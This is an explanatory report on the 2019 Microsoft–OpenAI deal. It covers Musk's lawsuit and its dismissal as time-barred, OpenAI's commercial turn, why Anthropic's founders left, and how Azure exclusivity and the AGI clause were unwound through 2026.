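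Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020 are harder to dismiss. Someone at the meeting did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what the judge presumed was OpenAI. Nadella commented that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". The meeting took place a month after Musk's public remark and fifteen months after the deal, so the notes cannot establish what Microsoft knew when it signed. But the meeting did precede Microsoft's investment of another $2 billion in March 2021.

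Wetter testified that Microsoft's due diligence found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Scott did not know whether anyone had checked for compliance with nonprofit law. Microsoft knew what OpenAI had promised, because one of its slide decks from August 2016 quoted the founding pledge. It is much less clear that anyone at Microsoft believed OpenAI would break the law by taking the investment.

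### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed the suit in August 2024. His central claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated assets for the purpose the donor intended. Only a gift for a specific purpose, rather than for a charity's general purposes, can create such a trust. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. His lawyers relied partly on a 2015 text message, which is weak evidence of a condition. In it, he responded to Altman's request for $30 million by proposing to discuss governance, since he did not want to fund something going in "the wrong direction". OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce.

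Musk had better evidence that OpenAI's leaders had misled him. In September 2017, Altman told him he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman gave similar assurances. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were running a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie". Brockman wrote this twenty months before Microsoft invested, so the notes are stronger evidence against OpenAI's founders than against the deal.

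On January 15, 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. She dismissed two claims against Microsoft but kept the claim that it had aided and abetted a breach of duty. To win on that claim, Musk had to prove that OpenAI's leaders had breached a duty, that Microsoft actually knew about the breach and that Microsoft gave them substantial help. In its motion, Microsoft disputed only that it knew. The judge thought the evidence, including Scott's email, the October 2020 notes and the 2022 restructuring plan, was enough to put that question to a jury. She did not find that Microsoft knew, because at that stage a judge must read the evidence in favor of the side opposing dismissal.

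The court did not decide whether OpenAI held Musk's donations in trust, whether it breached that trust or whether Microsoft knowingly helped. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. This was the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they did not need to answer the others. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

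The publicity around the 2019 deal helped the defendants argue that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged breach, so his suit was late if that date fell before August 2021. By then Altman had sent him a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP and a draft of its public announcement, and Musk had asked Altman to make clear that Musk himself had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. The companies had also announced the $1 billion investment and the exclusive cloud partnership. Eleven months before the cutoff, Musk had called OpenAI "captured", which made it hard to argue that he had not noticed. Microsoft's lawyer asked Nadella whether Musk had ever contacted him to object to the deals of 2019, 2020 and 2023. Nadella said no, and added that they had each other's phone numbers.

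Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he learned the full extent only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. He had a point about the details. Altman had told him that OpenAI LP's investors "should never expect a profit", but the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him the specifics of the profit cap or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. The terms of Microsoft's license and veto were also secret. The jurors evidently thought that the public facts, including the investment itself, were enough to alert him earlier.

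Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, argues more generally that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' obligations. California courts began to let people other than the attorney general sue over charitable trusts partly because leaving enforcement to one official was impractical, but a donor who must sue within three years without seeing the contracts is not obviously a better safeguard.

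Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge expected Musk to struggle on appeal because the date his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. The use of an advisory jury might give him an opening. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern law professor, explained in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Musk could also pursue his antitrust claims in a second phase, but Swift (2026) reported that one of the judge's takeaways from the trial was that the AI industry has "a lot of competition".

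## How the deal affected OpenAI's commercial turn, and how Azure exclusivity ended

In July 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product would mean changing its focus. By February 2023, it was charging $20 a month for ChatGPT. The 2019 deal only partly explains this change. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's capital in between, but OpenAI had made some of its commercial plans before Microsoft invested, and Microsoft made some of its demands only when OpenAI sought more money.

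### Karen Hao's account

The journalist Karen Hao has made the best-known case that the search for money changed OpenAI. For a February 2020 investigation in MIT Technology Review, she spent three days at OpenAI's office and did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees and others who knew the company. Many insisted on anonymity. She concluded that OpenAI had let competitiveness and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" erode its ideals of transparency and openness, but she stopped short of dismissing its humanitarian mission, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) noted.

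Microsoft had only a small part in OpenAI's commercial turn. According to the summary in *OpenAI Under Fire*, OpenAI found early on that it needed far more money to keep pace with rivals such as Google's DeepMind, so it set up a for-profit arm and then took Microsoft's investment. In this account, the deal was at least as much a result of the commercial turn as a cause of it.

That September, the same magazine reported in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) that in the months after the investment, Altman's internal messages began to emphasize that OpenAI had to commercialize its technology to keep supporting its work. This is good evidence that priorities shifted after the deal, but weaker evidence that Microsoft demanded the shift, because Altman would probably have sent similar messages after taking a billion dollars from any investor.

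Hao later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), and its publisher, Penguin Random House, links OpenAI's pace to Microsoft's billions. She interviewed about 260 people for the book, according to Big Think. OpenAI commented extensively on her 2020 article but then refused to speak to her for three years, and it withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters, according to The Nation (2025). Hao told Big Think that the company had not responded to the book, though Altman alluded to it in a post just before publication. Her account therefore relies heavily on people who chose to talk, but OpenAI has offered little to rebut it.

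### Plans that predated Microsoft's money

OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, and Altman was pitching an AI hardware business to Microsoft by March 2018. OpenAI announced OpenAI LP four months before Microsoft invested.

A book extract published by Big Think traces OpenAI's commercial turn to Musk's departure, which left Altman worried about paying salaries. "Elon is cutting off his support," he told Hoffman, who promised another $10 million and help raising more. The emergency must have eased fairly quickly, because Altman wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years. Still, the extract supports the view that OpenAI sought investors because it had lost its main donor.

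OpenAI had also become less open before the deal. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and many people speculated that it wanted to keep the option of licensing it. OpenAI released the full model later that year, after Microsoft had invested, which makes that theory less plausible.

OpenAI struggled to raise large sums without Microsoft. In late 2018 it was trying to raise $500 million, but by the following summer investors other than Microsoft had contributed only about $176 million. OpenAI would probably have become a business without Microsoft, but a much smaller one.

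The difference in size affected how commercial OpenAI had to be. A laboratory with $176 million might have managed for a few years on modest licensing income, but one that spent $1 billion, mostly on computing, would soon have to raise several billion more.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, whose team had built OpenAI's language model GPT-3, decided to leave with his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues. They founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. People often cite their departure as proof that the Microsoft deal changed OpenAI. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, cited two people familiar with the split who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment.

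In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei flatly denied that the deal was the reason. He also denied that the group had objected to commercialization, noting that he had worked on commercializing GPT-3 himself. But he acknowledged "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft".

Amodei had pressed for a "merge and assist" commitment in OpenAI's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely and would help it instead. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of his notes, this was his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations, and he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto such a merger. The terms in OpenAI's June 2019 memo support his account. Under them, OpenAI could still have stopped competing and offered help, but it would have needed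 Microsoft's agreement to merge with a safer rival.

Amodei then stayed for more than a year, and he had other grievances. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* reports that Altman had assured him Brockman and Sutskever would have no authority over him, and that he later learned they could fire him. In 2020, by the same account, Altman accused the Amodeis of organizing negative feedback about him to the board. Dario Amodei would reportedly stay only if he reported directly to the board and never worked with Brockman again. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* dates his loss of trust in parts of the leadership to 2017–2018, before the deal.

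Amodei has a reason to play down the Microsoft deal, because Anthropic has since taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. But his reported conditions for staying at OpenAI had nothing to do with Microsoft, and his explanation for leaving has been fairly consistent. Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026) quotes him as saying in June 2026 that there was little point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". The deal probably deepened a distrust that already existed, so it is too simple to say that Anthropic's founders left because of it.

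### The supercomputer and GPT-3

OpenAI soon got the computing power it had wanted from the deal. Within six months, the companies had built their first AI supercomputer, according to GeekWire. Microsoft announced in May 2020 that the machine had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores. Two years earlier, OpenAI had been training its Dota 2 bots on 256 GPUs.

OpenAI used the supercomputer to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-large, the Google model that had taken Microsoft six months to replicate. GPT-3's training is the clearest effect of the 2019 terms, since the collaboration agreement required Microsoft to build the supercomputer.

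In September 2020, Microsoft announced that it had "exclusively" licensed GPT-3. The word was a little misleading because, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out, OpenAI would keep selling access through its own API. Other companies' programs could send text to GPT-3 through the API and receive its output, but only Microsoft could take the underlying model and build it into its own products.

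The license appears to be the one in the 2019 agreement, which gave Microsoft exclusive commercial rights to one model for one year. But Microsoft's lawyer referred at trial to a separate deal in 2020, so the companies may have negotiated new terms.

No known term of the 2019 agreement required OpenAI to sell an API, so this part of the commercial turn was OpenAI's own choice. In July 2019 it had presented licensing as a way to avoid building a product, but a little over a year later it was both licensing its technology and building a product.

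The 2019 license also does little to explain why GPT-3 stayed closed. If it covered GPT-3, it prevented an open-source release only until about September 2021, and OpenAI did not release the model then either. Later contracts may have been stricter. When the companies revised their agreement in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "now able to release open weight models", whose parameters anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria. The word "now" implies that some earlier agreement had restricted such releases more broadly than the 2019 clause, which covered one model for one year.

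### The price of the next investment

The 2019 contract gave Microsoft a share of any profits but, as far as is known, did not require OpenAI to earn them quickly. By February 2021, Altman was negotiating for more money and offering quick profits. He told Microsoft's team that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet", and that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" so that Microsoft would be enthusiastic about investing again soon (GeekWire). The companies closed a round of up to $2 billion in March and did not disclose it until January 2023.

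In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tied its support for OpenAI to a goal of $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that this was the goal people inside the company cited most that year. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify an investment of as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the goal was important for "Microsoft's continued investments". OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing staff and its business with corporate customers.

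This is the best evidence that Microsoft's money made OpenAI more commercial, but it is secondhand. Murati recorded Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said, and a chief executive may find it useful to attribute a target to an investor when he wants his staff to hit it. But she wrote her notes at the time, and they show what OpenAI's employees believed they were working toward.

Nadella's text messages about ChatGPT are weaker evidence. OpenAI launched the chatbot on November 30, 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. In mid-January, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI planned to start charging for it. Altman was already hoping to be ready by the end of the month, and wrote that the only reason to rush was that OpenAI had run out of computing capacity. He asked if Nadella had a preference, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". Two weeks later, Nadella asked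 how many subscribers it had, and Altman explained that legal issues had delayed the paid version.

In the messages, Altman had a plan and a date for charging before Nadella expressed any opinion, so GeekWire overstates Microsoft's role when it describes this as Microsoft pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT. OpenAI had also turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, and charging was an obvious way to ration a service it could not expand fast enough. OpenAI launched the subscription on February 1, about a week after Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment.

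No known term of the 2019 deal set a revenue target or required OpenAI to sell subscriptions, but Azure exclusivity probably contributed indirectly to OpenAI's commercial turn. Amazon and Google were among the few other companies that could have invested billions, but they had little reason to pay for computing that OpenAI would have to buy from Microsoft. So OpenAI had few alternatives to Microsoft in 2021 and 2022, and Microsoft could ask for more in return for its money.

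### How Azure exclusivity ended

At first, OpenAI "barely generated revenue as a customer of Azure", according to internal data seen by The Information, because the deal included a lot of Azure credits. MIT Technology Review had reported in 2020 that Microsoft split the original $1 billion between cash and credits. Brockman called it a cash investment in 2019, but given these reports, he was probably describing only part of it. OpenAI could not have spent the credits at Google or Amazon even if the contract had let it switch.

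Microsoft's income from the partnership grew later. Wetter testified that the partnership had generated about $9.5 billion in direct revenue for Microsoft through March 2025. The Information used a broader measure that included Azure rentals and sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and counted more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025. Wetter put Microsoft's total OpenAI-related spending, including data centers and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026.

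Microsoft reaffirmed in January 2023 that it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, with ChatGPT's demand for computing still growing, the companies loosened the arrangement, leaving Microsoft with only a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could then buy additional computing elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it.

OpenAI was released from that restriction as part of a larger trade. It wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated public purpose against its owners' profits. A financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required OpenAI to complete the conversion by the end of 2025. Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion, so OpenAI could not collect the money until Microsoft agreed.

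The companies then had to decide how large a share Microsoft's capped profit rights were worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft because its profit rights were capped, so a claim worth $60 billion, for example, would be about a third of a company valued at $177 billion but only a sixth of one valued at $353 billion. The companies settled on 32.5 percent, which new investment diluted to about 27 percent.

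On October 28, 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's stake was worth approximately $135 billion, and its return was no longer capped. The original caps had limited that return to $92 billion. The veto probably turned out to be the most valuable of the 2019 terms for Microsoft.

Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, which had been its first cloud supplier. OpenAI could now buy computing from any provider, but its API products still had to run on Azure, except when sold to US national security customers. Its other products could run on any cloud.

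This distinction became awkward in February 2026, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure was still the exclusive host for "stateless" APIs, which keep no record of earlier requests. If a customer made a stateless request to an OpenAI model through Amazon, Azure would still have to process it.

The companies dropped this last form of exclusivity two months later. Under an agreement announced on April 27, 2026, OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud, and Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) now calls Microsoft its "primary cloud partner", which is almost exactly how it described Azure in 2016, before any exclusivity.

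### The AGI exclusion and what Microsoft kept

The companies had also been weakening the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license. In 2019 they let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been achieved. Under a 2023 agreement that Willison traces through press reports, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The exclusion was supposed to keep AGI out of investors' hands, but this test delayed it until OpenAI could afford to pay those investors in full.

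In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's license to 2032 and expanded it to cover models built after AGI. The license had been due to run through 2030, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Under the new terms, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to some confidential research methods, but not its access to the models.

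The April 2026 agreement removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. OpenAI's revenue payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. GeekWire also reported that the companies had removed it. OpenAI had offered the AGI exclusion in 2019 as the main limit on what Microsoft could buy, and gave it up in later deals.

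Microsoft lost its exclusive license in the same agreement, so OpenAI can now license its models to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI must release its products on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage as before, up to a fixed total. Microsoft remains one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.
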